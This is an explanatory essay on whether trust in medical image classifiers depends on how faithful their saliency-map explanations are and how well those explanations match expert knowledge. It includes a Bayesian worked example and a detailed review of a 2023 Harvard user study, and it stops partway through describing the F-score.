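# Does trust in a classifier depend on how faithful its explanations are and how well they match what people know?

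## Explanations, faithfulness, alignment and trust

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into spam or not spam, or chest X-rays into "pneumothorax" or "no pneumothorax" (a pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which makes the lung collapse). Most image classifiers are neural networks. Training a network on thousands of labelled examples adjusts its millions of internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Nobody writes down the rule that the network learns, and working it out from the numbers is very hard.

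Developers test the classifier on labelled examples kept out of training, and the share it gets right is its test accuracy. Medical papers more often give the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease above a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

### What a test figure leaves out

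A classifier can score well for a bad reason, so this figure alone may not be enough for a hospital or regulator deciding whether to approve one. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, in line with published results. But when a radiologist reviewed the cases it had missed, many had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. In the test set, 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain. The AUC was 0.94 on those cases and 0.77 on the rest. The patients without drains were untreated, and they may die if the pneumothorax is missed.

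A feature like the drain, which predicts the label in the data but has no proper bearing on the task, is a shortcut. Because patients with drains could also have larger and more obvious collapses, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, graded 760 pneumothorax cases from a Munich hospital by size. Drains still made a difference between cases of similar size, and detection got worse when the comparison patients, who had no pneumothorax, also had drains. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) documents signs of the same problem in a more recent chest X-ray system, whose confidence in a pneumothorax was higher for unaffected patients with a drain than for those without one.

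A classifier's test results also may not hold for data from another place. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two classifiers on X-rays from one American hospital and ran them on X-rays from elsewhere. With the decision threshold unchanged, the share of fluid-filled lungs that one classifier detected fell from 42% to under 1% at Stanford.

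### Post hoc explanations

So it is reasonable to ask what the classifier bases its answers on. A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's prediction, produced afterwards by a separate method. The most common kind is a feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a number for how much it counted towards the prediction. For an image, software shows these numbers as a coloured overlay called a saliency map, or heatmap.

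One popular method is LIME. In the version that Chapagai and colleagues ran, LIME divides the X-ray into patches, blanks out different combinations of them 1,000 times, and records the classifier's score each time. It then fits a simple weighted sum that predicts the score based on which patches are visible. The map highlights patches with large positive weights. Other methods use the network's internals instead, but they also produce an X-ray with some areas highlighted.

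If the map highlights the chest drain, and the map is right about the classifier, the person judging the classifier has learned something that could not be seen from its AUC of 0.87. But the map may be wrong, because the weighted sum only approximates the network, sometimes poorly.

### Faithfulness and alignment

In a Harvard experiment with 22 computer science students and 22 doctors, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (*Is Ignorance Bliss?*, 2023) compared two properties of explanations, faithfulness and alignment. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. A feature attribution is faithful if the features it ranks highly are important to the prediction and those it ranks low are not. Alignment is how well the highlighted features match human knowledge of the task. For a network that detects dogs, a map is aligned if it highlights the dog rather than the lawn.

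Faithfulness is therefore a relation between the explanation and the model, and alignment a relation between the explanation and what people know. Either can hold without the other. Imagine one pneumothorax classifier that uses the edge of the collapsed lung, as a radiologist would, and another that uses the drain. Pairing them with different maps gives all four combinations:

| | Aligned | Unaligned |
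|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | **A.** The classifier uses the lung edge, and the map highlights the lung edge. | **B.** The classifier uses the drain, and the map highlights the drain. |
| **Unfaithful** | **C.** The classifier uses the drain, but the map highlights the lung edge. | **D.** The classifier uses the lung edge, but the map highlights a letter marker in the corner of the film. |

Cells A and C show the same map and differ only in the classifier, which the viewer cannot see. In cell D, the map looks alarming although the classifier is sound.

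Both B and C are plausible. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), of the US Food and Drug Administration, give an example of B in *Evaluating Explainability*, in which a flawed classifier separates sick patients from healthy ones by the patient information printed in the background, and the heatmap correctly highlights that text. For C, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, cites a finding that some saliency maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in an image without access to the classifier. Such a map could trace the outline of a lung well whatever the classifier had used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, think C may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will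 reoffend, reads a convincing explanation, and takes it for the model's actual reasoning.

The cells are extremes. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies the model and so loses something. Alignment also comes in degrees.

Terminology varies between papers. Faithfulness is also called fidelity, correctness, truthfulness and descriptive accuracy. Alignment is usually called plausibility, and sometimes coherence, persuasiveness or meaningfulness. These terms are not perfect synonyms, and even a single term can have different definitions. Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, whereas Lago and colleagues define it as agreement with a human explanation that serves as the correct answer. AI-safety researchers use "alignment" for the project of getting AI systems to act on human values,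 but from here on the word means only the match between an explanation and human knowledge.

People can't judge faithfulness just by looking at an explanation because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Researchers use indirect tests instead. They delete the highlighted part of the image and see whether the classifier's score drops, or they scramble the network's learned numbers and see whether the map changes. A map that stays the same cannot have depended on what the network learned. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, the results of deletion tests depend on the size of the deleted pieces and on what replaces them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats every available test as a proxy that may capture only some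 aspects of faithfulness. For their participants, Han and colleagues reduced faithfulness to one number between 0 and 1, the F-score.

### Measuring alignment

Alignment is easier to measure, because an expert can outline the region that matters and software can compare the outline with the map. One common measure, intersection over union, divides the area that the two regions share by the total area that they cover together, so 0 means no overlap and 1 means a perfect match. Another, the Pointing Game, checks only whether the brightest point of the map falls inside the expert's outline. On 520 findings from Stanford X-rays, Chapagai and colleagues report that the brightest point fell inside the outline 57.5% of the time for the better of their two classifiers. Radiologists who marked a single point on the same findings hit the outline 88.8% of the time.

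Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, in *Explanation Alignment*, average such scores over a whole dataset to get one figure per model. In one experiment, they added a small coloured square to the corner of images of handwritten digits. They trained one network on images where the colour indicated the digit and another on images where the colour was random. Both were at least 98% accurate on test images where the colour matched the digit. The brightest point of the saliency map lay on the digit in 69.9% of images for the network trained on random colours, and in 4.8% for the network trained on matching colours. The latter's accuracy fell to 46% when the colours no longer matched, so in this case low alignment was a sign of a shortcut that could not be seen from the original test accuracy.

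The score is not always this easy to interpret, because it also depends on who defines the right region and which method produces the map. Bang and colleagues trained three networks to recognise smiles, all 92% or 93% accurate. The brightest point on the map was on the mouth in 84% of images for one network and in 0.2% for another, whose maps centred on the nose. People read smiles from cheeks and eyes as well as mouths, so it is hard to say whether the second network is wrong. Across a larger set of networks, the average overlap ranged from 0 to 0.2 with one saliency method and from 0.1 to 0.6 with another. A low score can therefore come from a bad model, a bad map or too narrow an outline of the right region.

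For explanations in words, a list of criteria replaces the outline. For *T-FIX*, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2026) asked doctors, astrophysicists and psychologists what an expert would attend to in seven tasks. One criterion for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is age over 65. A language model then breaks an explanation into single claims, groups the claims under the criteria, and scores each group 1, 0.5 or 0 for a full, partial or absent match. Each claim gets the highest score of any group it belongs to, or 0 if it is irrelevant, and the explanation's score is the average over all its claims. Language models available in January 2026 scored between 0.30 and 0.56 on sepsis, and between 0.66 and 0.92 on naming the emotion in a Reddit comment. Havaldar and colleagues distinguish this "expert alignment" from plausibility, which they take to be how reasonable an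 explanation seems to an average observer.

None of these scores is a good guide to whether an answer is correct. Havaldar and colleagues found mostly weak or statistically insignificant correlations between expert alignment and accuracy. Chapagai and colleagues used a cruder measure, how concentrated the map was on the chest rather than the rest of the film. At the training hospital, this measure separated correct alarms from false ones about as well as chance.

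Even so, researchers have often judged explanation methods by alignment alone. Han and colleagues criticize this, citing both well-known methods whose inventors promoted them with visibly cleaner maps and medical studies that compared a model's top features with the experts' choices. Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, make the same criticism about the explanations that language models give for their own answers. Convenience must be part of the reason, since datasets come with expert outlines but not with a record of what a network used. The practice is a bad one because, as Nauta and colleagues explain, an odd-looking map may result from a flaw in the model or in the explanation method, and researchers cannot tell which by looking at the map. Judging by alignment alone would therefore penalize a method that accurately revealed a model's use of a shortcut.

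*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tests faithfulness and alignment separately. It compares medical heatmaps with radiologists' outlines, and it also covers each image patch by patch to see which patches change the output. Every vision-language system tested failed at least one of the tests, while classifiers built for chest X-rays passed them all.

### Three things called trust

Developers usually offer explanations to increase trust, a term that also has more than one meaning. It can mean a judgment of the whole model. Han and colleagues measured this by asking participants to imagine advising a company or regulator and to choose one of five answers, from "reject the model" to "recommend the model", scored from -2 to +2.

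Trust can also mean a rating on a questionnaire, where people say how far they agree that a system or its explanation is reliable, clear or relevant. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), a study of a muscle disease, seven radiologists rated saliency maps this way, and none agreed that the maps were specific. A radiologist could hold this opinion of the maps and still think well of the classifier. Trust in an explanation is easily confused with trust in the model. Han and colleagues, for example, phrase their research question once as trust "in the model" and once as trust "in the explanation", although they asked for a verdict on the model.

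Finally, reliance is trust shown in behaviour, measured by how often a person follows the model's predictions on individual cases. It may not match the trust people report on a questionnaire, and good reliance does not show that explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to follow the model only when it highlights words, and would make better decisions, even though the highlights do not reflect how the model works.

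Han and colleagues asked whether the faithfulness or alignment of a post hoc explanation affects people's trust in the model. They also asked whether the answer is the same for domain experts, who know which features distinguish the classes, as for laypeople, who do not. The second question matters because the two groups have different information. If an explanation highlights the edge of a lung, a layperson cannot tell whether a pneumothorax would appear there. A radiologist can, but is no better able than the layperson to tell whether the classifier used that region.

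## What a rational judge should conclude from an explanation

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) say that someone trusts a model if they believe it will keep to some "contract", such as finding pneumothorax in untreated patients, and stand to lose if it doesn't. They call the trust warranted if the model's ability to keep the contract causes it. One can test this by changing the model, say by damaging it, and seeing whether the trust changes too. Suppose a doctor trusts an accurate model because it has an attractive interface. The model deserves her trust, but the trust is unwarranted because she would trust a worthless model with the same interface just as much. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

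A radiologist faces this problem in cells A and C. She sees a map of the lung edge in both, but the classifier in C uses the chest drain. If she trusts both models because the map looks right, her trust does not depend on the classifier. She needs to know how faithful the map is, and how much a map that faithful should change her mind.

### A worked example

Suppose a rational judge starts 80% confident that a pneumothorax classifier uses the right features. She then sees a saliency map with an F-score of either 0.95 or 0.05, values like those Han and colleagues showed their participants. Suppose also that the F-score is the probability that the map shows the features the classifier used, and that otherwise the map is arbitrary and lands on an aligned region half the time. She cannot see inside the classifier, so her four cells are the combinations of a high or low F-score with an aligned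 or unaligned map.

Take the high score first. If the classifier uses the right features, an aligned map can come about in two ways. Either the map is correct (probability 0.95), or it is arbitrary and happens to land on the lung edge (0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025), which makes 0.975 in total. If the classifier uses the wrong features, only the lucky accident can produce an aligned map, with probability 0.025. An aligned map is therefore 39 times as likely from a sound classifier as from a flawed one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines these figures with her starting confidence (the prior):

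A: (0.8 × 0.975) / (0.8 × 0.975 + 0.2 × 0.025) = 0.780 / 0.785 ≈ 0.99

For an unaligned map with the same score, the two probabilities change places:

B: (0.8 × 0.025) / (0.8 × 0.025 + 0.2 × 0.975) = 0.020 / 0.215 ≈ 0.09

With an F-score of 0.05, a sound classifier gives an aligned map with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525, and a flawed one with probability 0.475. These are nearly equal, so it hardly matters which map she sees:

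C: (0.8 × 0.525) / (0.8 × 0.525 + 0.2 × 0.475) = 0.420 / 0.515 ≈ 0.82

D: (0.8 × 0.475) / (0.8 × 0.475 + 0.2 × 0.525) = 0.380 / 0.485 ≈ 0.78

Alignment makes a difference of 90 percentage points when the F-score is high and 3 when it is low. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. The ideal order is A, C, D, B. B ranks far below D even though its explanation is more faithful, because a faithful map of the drain is strong evidence of a flaw, while an unfaithful map of a letter marker is evidence of almost nothing. The F-score helps the judge decide whether to blame an odd-looking map on the model or on the explanation method.

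A simple rule like "trust models with faithful explanations" or "trust models with aligned explanations" would not produce this pattern. Averaged over aligned and unaligned maps, a high F-score lowers the ideal judge's confidence from 0.80 to 0.54. An experiment that reported only the average effect of faithfulness would make it look as if she wrongly counted faithfulness against a model.

### What the numbers depend on

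The prior of 0.8 was arbitrary. Here are the results for some others:

| Prior | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 0.99 | above 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The prior changes the size of the gaps between the cases but not their order, and C and D always stay close to the prior. A sceptic who starts at 0.2 finds the aligned, faithful map surprising, and A stands far above the rest. A judge who starts at 0.99 is still at 0.72 after seeing B, and might reasonably recommend the model. So a favourable verdict in B does not prove that someone has reasoned badly, unless we know their prior. A high prior could come partly from a good test result, though this is weak evidence where shortcuts are common, as the digit-reading networks of Bang and colleagues illustrate.

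Reading the F-score as a probability is also a simplification. Han and colleagues use a simple model to imitate the classifier around one image, and define the F-score as the share of altered copies of that image on which the two models give the same or a similar output. The score can therefore be high even when the two models use different features. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. Because both correlate with race in the data, a rule that uses race could reproduce the model's predictions fairly well, although the model itself doesn't use race. *How do I fool you?* (2019) adds that even an explanation with perfect fidelity can use entirely different features from the model.

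High and low scores can both mislead. If the classifier's output hardly changes across the altered copies, a stand-in that ignores the image would score close to 1. In a task with two classes, a stand-in that gave the opposite answer to the classifier 95% of the time would score 0.05, but reversing its answers would raise the score to 0.95.

If an F-score of 0.95 justified only a 0.7 probability that the map shows the real features, A would be 0.96 and B would be 0.41. B would still be last by a wide margin, so the ordering in the example is fairly robust, although the exact figures are not.

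Judging a classifier by whether it "uses the right features" assumes that it also uses them well. A saliency map shows where the important pixels are, but not what the network does with them. Rudin reproduces two maps for one photograph of a dog, one explaining the label "Siberian husky" and the other the label "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. A judge who reaches 0.99 in cell A should be confident that the classifier uses the lung edge, but needs a test set to find out how well it does so.

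### A judge who cannot assess alignment

Suppose a layperson sees the same chest X-ray and the same map. The F-score is 0.95, but he cannot tell whether he is in A or B. On the numbers above, there is a 78.5% chance that the map is aligned, in which case an expert would conclude 0.99, and a 21.5% chance that it is unaligned, in which case she would conclude 0.09. The weighted average is 0.8, which is where he started, so he should not change his estimate. With an F-score of 0.05, the same calculation again gives 0.8, so a low score gives him reason to distrust the explanation but not to change his estimate of the model.

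Jacovi, Miller and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They use "intrinsic trust" to mean trust that comes from seeing how a model reasons. To gain it, a person must understand the model's true reasoning, and that reasoning must match the person's existing idea of good reasoning. Someone who has no such idea gains no intrinsic trust, however simple the model is.

Han and colleagues report that laypeople's trust tended to follow the F-score, and they describe laypeople as "correctly" focusing on faithfulness, because a user should establish that an explanation is faithful before interpreting anything else about it. Checking faithfulness first seems right, but a high score shows only that the explanation is worth reading. A user who recommends the model because of the score, without being able to understand the explanation, may be recommending a model whose explanation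 shows that it relies on a shortcut.

He would have a better argument if sound classifiers were easier to imitate than flawed ones, because the F-score would then be some evidence about the model itself. Han and colleagues give no evidence that they are. The reverse could easily be true, since a rule about a drain may be simpler to imitate than a proper reading of the lung.

Rejecting a model because of a low score is easier to defend. Rudin argues that a low-fidelity explanation limits trust in both the explanation and the black box, because if we cannot know whether the explanation is correct, we cannot know whether to trust either. This goes too far as a claim about probability, since a classifier gets no worse when an explanation imitates it badly. But the decision to accept or reject a model also depends on how much confidence is required. A regulator may refuse to approve any medical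 classifier until the confidence that it uses the right features reaches 0.9. With a prior of 0.8, only cell A passes. C and D fail because nothing has raised confidence in them to 0.9, so in effect the regulator is rejecting a model that nobody has been able to check. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026) describe a similar requirement in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, where they write that a clinician needs sufficient reason to believe in a system and that opacity takes such reasons away.

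A layperson who rejects models with low scores may well be right. But the same burden of proof applies to a model with a high score, because he can't check that one either until someone reads the map for him. A high score does mean that a radiologist's opinion is worth having, because it would move his estimate to 0.99 or 0.09. With a score of 0.05, her opinion would move his estimate by about two percentage points.

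### Should explanations be plausible?

One common position is that faithfulness comes first and plausibility second. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) first requires that an explanation reflect the model's decision process, then relies on doctors to spot the model's errors by judging how plausible the explanation is. This fits the worked example well. How much a judge can learn from an explanation's alignment with what people know depends on its faithfulness, just as the usefulness of a dial reading depends on the instrument's calibration.

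Researchers disagree about whether explanation methods should be chosen or trained to give plausible results. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a framework for evaluating explanations in explainable AI (XAI), keeps plausibility on its list of desirable properties, on the grounds that it helps people accept and interpret explanations. The fullest case against is *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023). It cites a review in which plausibility was the most popular criterion, used by 68 of the 181 papers that introduced an explanation method and tested it quantitatively.

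Its central argument is that an explanation method, like a telescope or an MRI scanner, should show whatever is there, so human explanations are the wrong standard for judging it. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) also objects to this standard, because people's prior knowledge is independent of the model.

The example can give a rough estimate of how much less a judge learns when a method is tuned for plausibility instead of faithfulness. Suppose developers tune a method until half its maps show the features the classifier actually uses and the other half show the region people expect. An aligned map is then only twice as likely from a sound classifier as from a flawed one, so it raises the judge's confidence that the classifier is sound from 0.80 to 0.89 instead of 0.99. She will learn little from these maps, almost all of which will look reassuring.

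Sensible-looking maps can be evidence that an explanation method is faithful, as defenders of plausibility might argue, but only for someone who already has confidence in the model. The argument is that if a model is good, its faithful explanations should look sensible. In the original example, an untuned method shows the real features half the time and is otherwise arbitrary. If the classifier has an 80% chance of being sound, an aligned map raises the probability that the map is faithful from 0.50 to 0.62. If the classifier's chance of being sound is 50%, the same map does not raise that probability at all. Researchers could use this inference to compare methods on a model they know to be sound, but using the result as evidence for that same model would be circular.

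An explanation can also be easy to understand without being plausible, which weakens the argument that explanations should be plausible so that people can interpret them. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* describes a classifier that tells bees from flies, with a heatmap that covers a flower. The heatmap is baffling on its own, but a caption naming the flower as the feature lets the viewer see at once what has gone wrong, even though the explanation is no more plausible.

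Even a faithful method can do harm if people find its explanations equally convincing when the model is right and when it is wrong. The same paper proves a theorem about reliance, which made-up numbers can illustrate. Say a model is right 90% of the time and a doctor 80%. If she accepts 70% of its answers regardless of whether they are correct, and otherwise uses her own judgment, the pair are right 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 80% = 87% of the time, which is worse than the model alone. As long as she accepts answers regardless of correctness, no rate of acceptance takes the pair above 90%. To beat the model, she has to accept a larger share of its correct answers than of its wrong ones. If she accepts 95% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones, and is right on 80% of those she rejects, the pair reach about 94%. Plausibility is therefore useful if explanations are more plausible when the model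 is correct, and the paper recommends that developers aim for this link instead of plausibility in general.

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg also object on ethical grounds to systems built to give plausible explanations. People who ask for an explanation want to understand a decision, but such a system aims to persuade them that the decision is correct. When the decision is wrong, Jacovi and Goldberg compare the difference between these aims to the difference between an innocent mistake and a lie.

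The same paper shows that faithfulness, as researchers usually define it, is not enough either. It examines text classifiers in which a selector highlights some words and a predictor gives an answer based on only those words. Researchers count the highlights as faithful because the predictor sees nothing else. But suppose a film review praises a history of Iran and is disappointed only that the film is so short. The selector could classify the review as negative because it mentions "Iran", then pass on only the word "disappointed". The explanation would be plausible and faithful by the usual definition, but it would conceal a prejudice. Jacovi and Goldberg also tried to predict such systems' answers on film reviews from only the positions of the highlighted words. For one system they succeeded 69% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This doesn't prove that the predictor used the positions,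 but nothing in the design prevents it from doing so.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on explanations written by language models, argues that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and that a faithful one may still be too technical to use. It also argues that plausibility depends on who is judging. An explanation that uses medical terminology may convince a patient even though a doctor sees faulty reasoning in it. If so, a plausibility score means little without a description of the people who gave it.

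### Features that people have missed

Human knowledge is incomplete, so an "unaligned" explanation is not necessarily wrong, although the example has so far treated it that way. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* excludes implausible explanations of correct predictions from its definition of a misleading explanation, because they may reveal a bias or a new discovery. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, similarly suggests that researchers could use models to generate hypotheses and then test them by experiment.

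We can add this to the calculation by keeping the 0.80 for familiar, correct features and splitting the remaining 0.20 into 0.05 for a genuine sign that nobody knows about and 0.15 for a shortcut. After a faithful but unaligned map, the probability that the classifier is sound, whether it uses familiar features or an unknown sign, is 0.32. If we split the 0.20 evenly instead, the probability is 0.55. How alarming cell B should be therefore depends on how much people already know about the task. Radiologists know what a chest drain is and why it is there, so a map that highlights one suggests a shortcut. A map that highlights an unfamiliar texture in a poorly understood disease is a reason to investigate.

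A feature can also be a real signal in the data and still be dangerous to use. Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia and gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Asthma patients did die less often, because they received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed treatment, they would have received less. A doctor's surprise at seeing "asthma lowers the risk" is valuable here because the test data agreed with the model and so would not have exposed the problem.

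### Could good tests be enough?

Some writers doubt that explanations are needed. Lipton observes that if trust is confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability serves no purpose. Shen (2022) defends this view in *Trust in AI*. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and heart patients who check their pulse after getting a pacemaker gradually learn to rely on the device. Shen concludes that being able to run a model at will and watch its behaviour is necessary and sufficient for trust, while interpretability is neither. Explanations even create a further problem, because people must decide whether to trust them too. The philosopher Alex London, as summarized by Mattioli and Pelillo, adds that medicine often succeeds with associations that have empirical support but no robust causal model behind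 them, and that demanding explanations may delay useful systems.

Christian Herzog, also cited by Mattioli and Pelillo, argues that trust needs justification and accountability as well as accuracy. Florian Boge and Axel Mosig want medical explanations to meet scientific standards and make testable causal claims. A more practical reply is that a test supports trust only if it resembles the situation in which people will use the model. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues describe trust based on performance as, in essence, trust in the evaluation scheme. The pneumonia model would have passed a test on past patients, and one of Chapagai and colleagues' classifiers did far worse at Stanford than at its home hospital.

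Shen recommends better tests, including tests on new kinds of data, which is a strong answer when people know what to test for. He grants that interpretability has an advantage when they cannot fully specify what they want from the model. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues discovered the problem with chest drains through a radiologist's review, without a saliency map. A map that highlighted the drain could have prompted the same comparison of patients with and without drains, and that comparison would have been just as informative even if the map were unfaithful.

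## How the 2023 Harvard study separated faithfulness and alignment from accuracy

The ideal judge in the worked example ranks the four cells A, C, D, B. To find out how real people rank them, an experimenter has to show each person a model from every cell while keeping the models alike in other ways. This is difficult with real classifiers, because one that uses the chest drain will probably differ in accuracy from one that uses the lung edge, and the experimenter can't simply choose how faithful an explanation method's maps will be. Han and colleagues therefore invented the classifiers, the maps and the F-scores.

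Few earlier experiments had varied faithfulness. Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues (2020) reviewed 21 comparative user studies in *Should We Trust (X)AI?*. Seventeen included explanations, but only two varied how faithful the explanations were. The review also cites Eiband and colleagues, who found little difference in trust between real and placebo explanations.

### What the participants did

The 22 students and 22 doctors filled in a survey. It began with some background on neural networks and post hoc explanations, including how to read an F-score and a saliency map. Participants then worked through three tasks, each with two classes:

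- **Male or female monarch butterfly.** Males have thin veins and black spots on their hindwings. Females have thick veins and no spots.
- **Monarch or viceroy butterfly.** Viceroys have horizontal lines on their hindwings and monarchs do not.
- **Lobar pneumonia or pneumothorax.** On an X-ray, this kind of pneumonia turns a lobe of the lung white, while a pneumothorax appears as a darker region.

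Each task had four images, one for each cell. Participants first classified each image without help. They then saw an explanation of a model's prediction, made up of a highlighted region and an F-score, and gave a verdict from -2 (reject) to +2 (recommend) while imagining themselves as an adviser. Each person gave twelve verdicts. At the end, Han and colleagues asked participants how they had decided, what else they would have liked to know, and whether they preferred accurate or interpretable models in medicine.

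The four cells allow four comparisons within each person. A minus B and C minus D show the effect of alignment at a fixed F-score, while A minus C and B minus D show the effect of the F-score at fixed alignment. Han and colleagues predicted that laypeople would respond only to the F-score and domain experts only to alignment. An expert who reasoned like the ideal judge would instead put A above C but B below D. B minus D is therefore the most revealing comparison. It is positive for someone who treats a high F-score as a merit in itself, zero for someone who ignores it, and negative for someone who uses it to decide how seriously to take the map.

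### Making experts and laypeople

The butterfly tasks let Han and colleagues decide who would be an expert by choosing whom to teach, since few people know the answers and anyone can learn them quickly. A comparison of doctors with students on X-rays alone would have been hard to interpret, because the two groups differ in age, professional responsibility and familiarity with machine learning as well as in medical knowledge.

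| Task | Students | Doctors | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male or female monarch (positive control) | Experts, after teaching | Laypeople | The groups differ |
| Monarch or viceroy (negative control) | Experts, after teaching | Experts, after teaching | The groups do not differ |
| Pneumonia or pneumothorax (experimental condition) | Laypeople | Experts, from medical school | The groups differ as in the positive control |

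A positive control is a condition in which an effect should appear if the experiment works. In this one, the students are the experts, and the task is about butterflies. If expertise is what matters, the students should judge butterfly models the way the doctors judge X-ray models, whereas if doctors were just harsher judges, they would be harsher than students on both. The negative control checks whether doctors and students still differ when both know the task.

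Each combination of experts and laypeople occurs in only one task, and there is no task in which both groups are laypeople. With about 20 people in each group, the negative control could also miss a moderate difference between the professions. Teaching the relevant knowledge to a random half of the students and a random half of the doctors would have separated the effect of knowledge from that of profession more cleanly.

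Besides creating expertise, the teaching may influence how students judge the map. A student who has just learned to look for black spots could take the lesson as a hint to judge the map by whether it highlights them. The X-ray task is a useful check on this because the doctors received no lesson before it.

Han and colleagues emailed every radiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital and every doctor at Massachusetts Eye and Ear Infirmary, so the doctors were not all specialists in chest X-rays. Professors teaching computer science courses in spring 2023 told the students about the survey. People in both groups chose whether to respond, so those who did may have been more interested in AI than their peers.

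The researchers used participants' own classifications to test their expertise, and for each task they included in the analysis only the experts who classified all four images correctly. All 22 students passed the test for butterfly sexes, 19 students and 20 doctors passed for butterfly species, and 17 doctors passed for X-rays.

The rule for selecting laypeople doesn't seem to fit the reported numbers. Han and colleagues write that they kept only laypeople who classified all four images incorrectly. Someone guessing between two classes would do that one time in 16, so about one person in a group of 22 should have remained. Yet they report that 20 doctors remained in the butterfly task and 18 students in the X-ray task. Removing only people who classified all four images correctly would leave about 21 of 22 guessers, which is much closer. If that was the real rule, the "laypeople" include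 some who got two or three images right, by luck or because they knew something.

### Removing other reasons for trust

Han and colleagues told participants that all four models were 97% accurate, so stated accuracy could not explain why a participant recommended one model and rejected another. Without this figure, someone who saw a map highlighting the background might have concluded that the model made many mistakes, and the experiment would have measured people's guesses about accuracy.

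Participants may have expected the four models to perform differently even though their reported accuracy was the same. The digit-reading network of Bang and colleagues was at least 98% accurate until the coloured squares stopped matching the digits. A sensible person might similarly expect the model in cell A to stay 97% accurate at a new hospital, but not the model in cell B. This is a good reason to distrust B, but it means the design separates explanations only from reported accuracy, not from the accuracy people expect in future.

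Participants also learned that each image involved a different model. Otherwise, a bad map for one image could have lowered trust in the model for the next three. But this meant people had to judge a whole model from one explanation of one prediction, whereas a real auditor would look at many. Participants could also still compare the images. By the fourth, they had probably noticed that the F-score was always very high or very low and that the map was either on or off the target, and they may have guessed the experiment's purpose.

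Han and colleagues drew the saliency maps in Adobe Illustrator so that each highlighted a clearly aligned or clearly unaligned region. Real maps are often less tidy. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, the breast MRI study, a popular method called Grad-CAM spread its highlighting more widely around a malignant lesion than the other methods that explained the same class. People shown real maps might have preferred the neater ones regardless of what they highlighted. Drawing the maps also let Han and colleagues pair either kind of map with either F-score, but they acknowledge that the results may not carry over perfectly to real explanations.

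The F-scores were extreme, such as 0.05 and 0.95. Scores this far apart give a small study its best chance of detecting an effect. If participants ignored the difference, it would not be because the numbers seemed too close to matter, as 0.6 and 0.8 might. However, an effect at the extremes does not show how people would respond to the middling scores that a real explanation might get.

Finally, the models were hypothetical, which allowed the researchers to hold accuracy constant across all four cells. But if a participant recommended the model in cell C, nobody could check whether it used a shortcut, because no such classifier existed. The study can therefore show what changes people's trust, but not directly whether that trust is warranted. Participants also risked nothing by recommending an imaginary model, so their verdicts reflect the belief that Jacovi, Miller and colleagues include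 in trust, but not the vulnerability.

### How the F-score works

The F-score comes from a framework in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022), an earlier paper with the same first author. The paper shows that LIME and seven other popular explanation methods all use a weighted sum to imitate the classifier on altered versions of the input. The methods differ in how they alter the input, which determines the "neighbourhood" of altered versions, and in how they measure the imitation's errors.

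Call the classifier f and the simple model g, and let t be the tolerance, the gap below which the user counts two outputs as similar. Then:

F-score = (number of altered copies x for which |f(x) − g(x)| < t) / (total number of altered copies)

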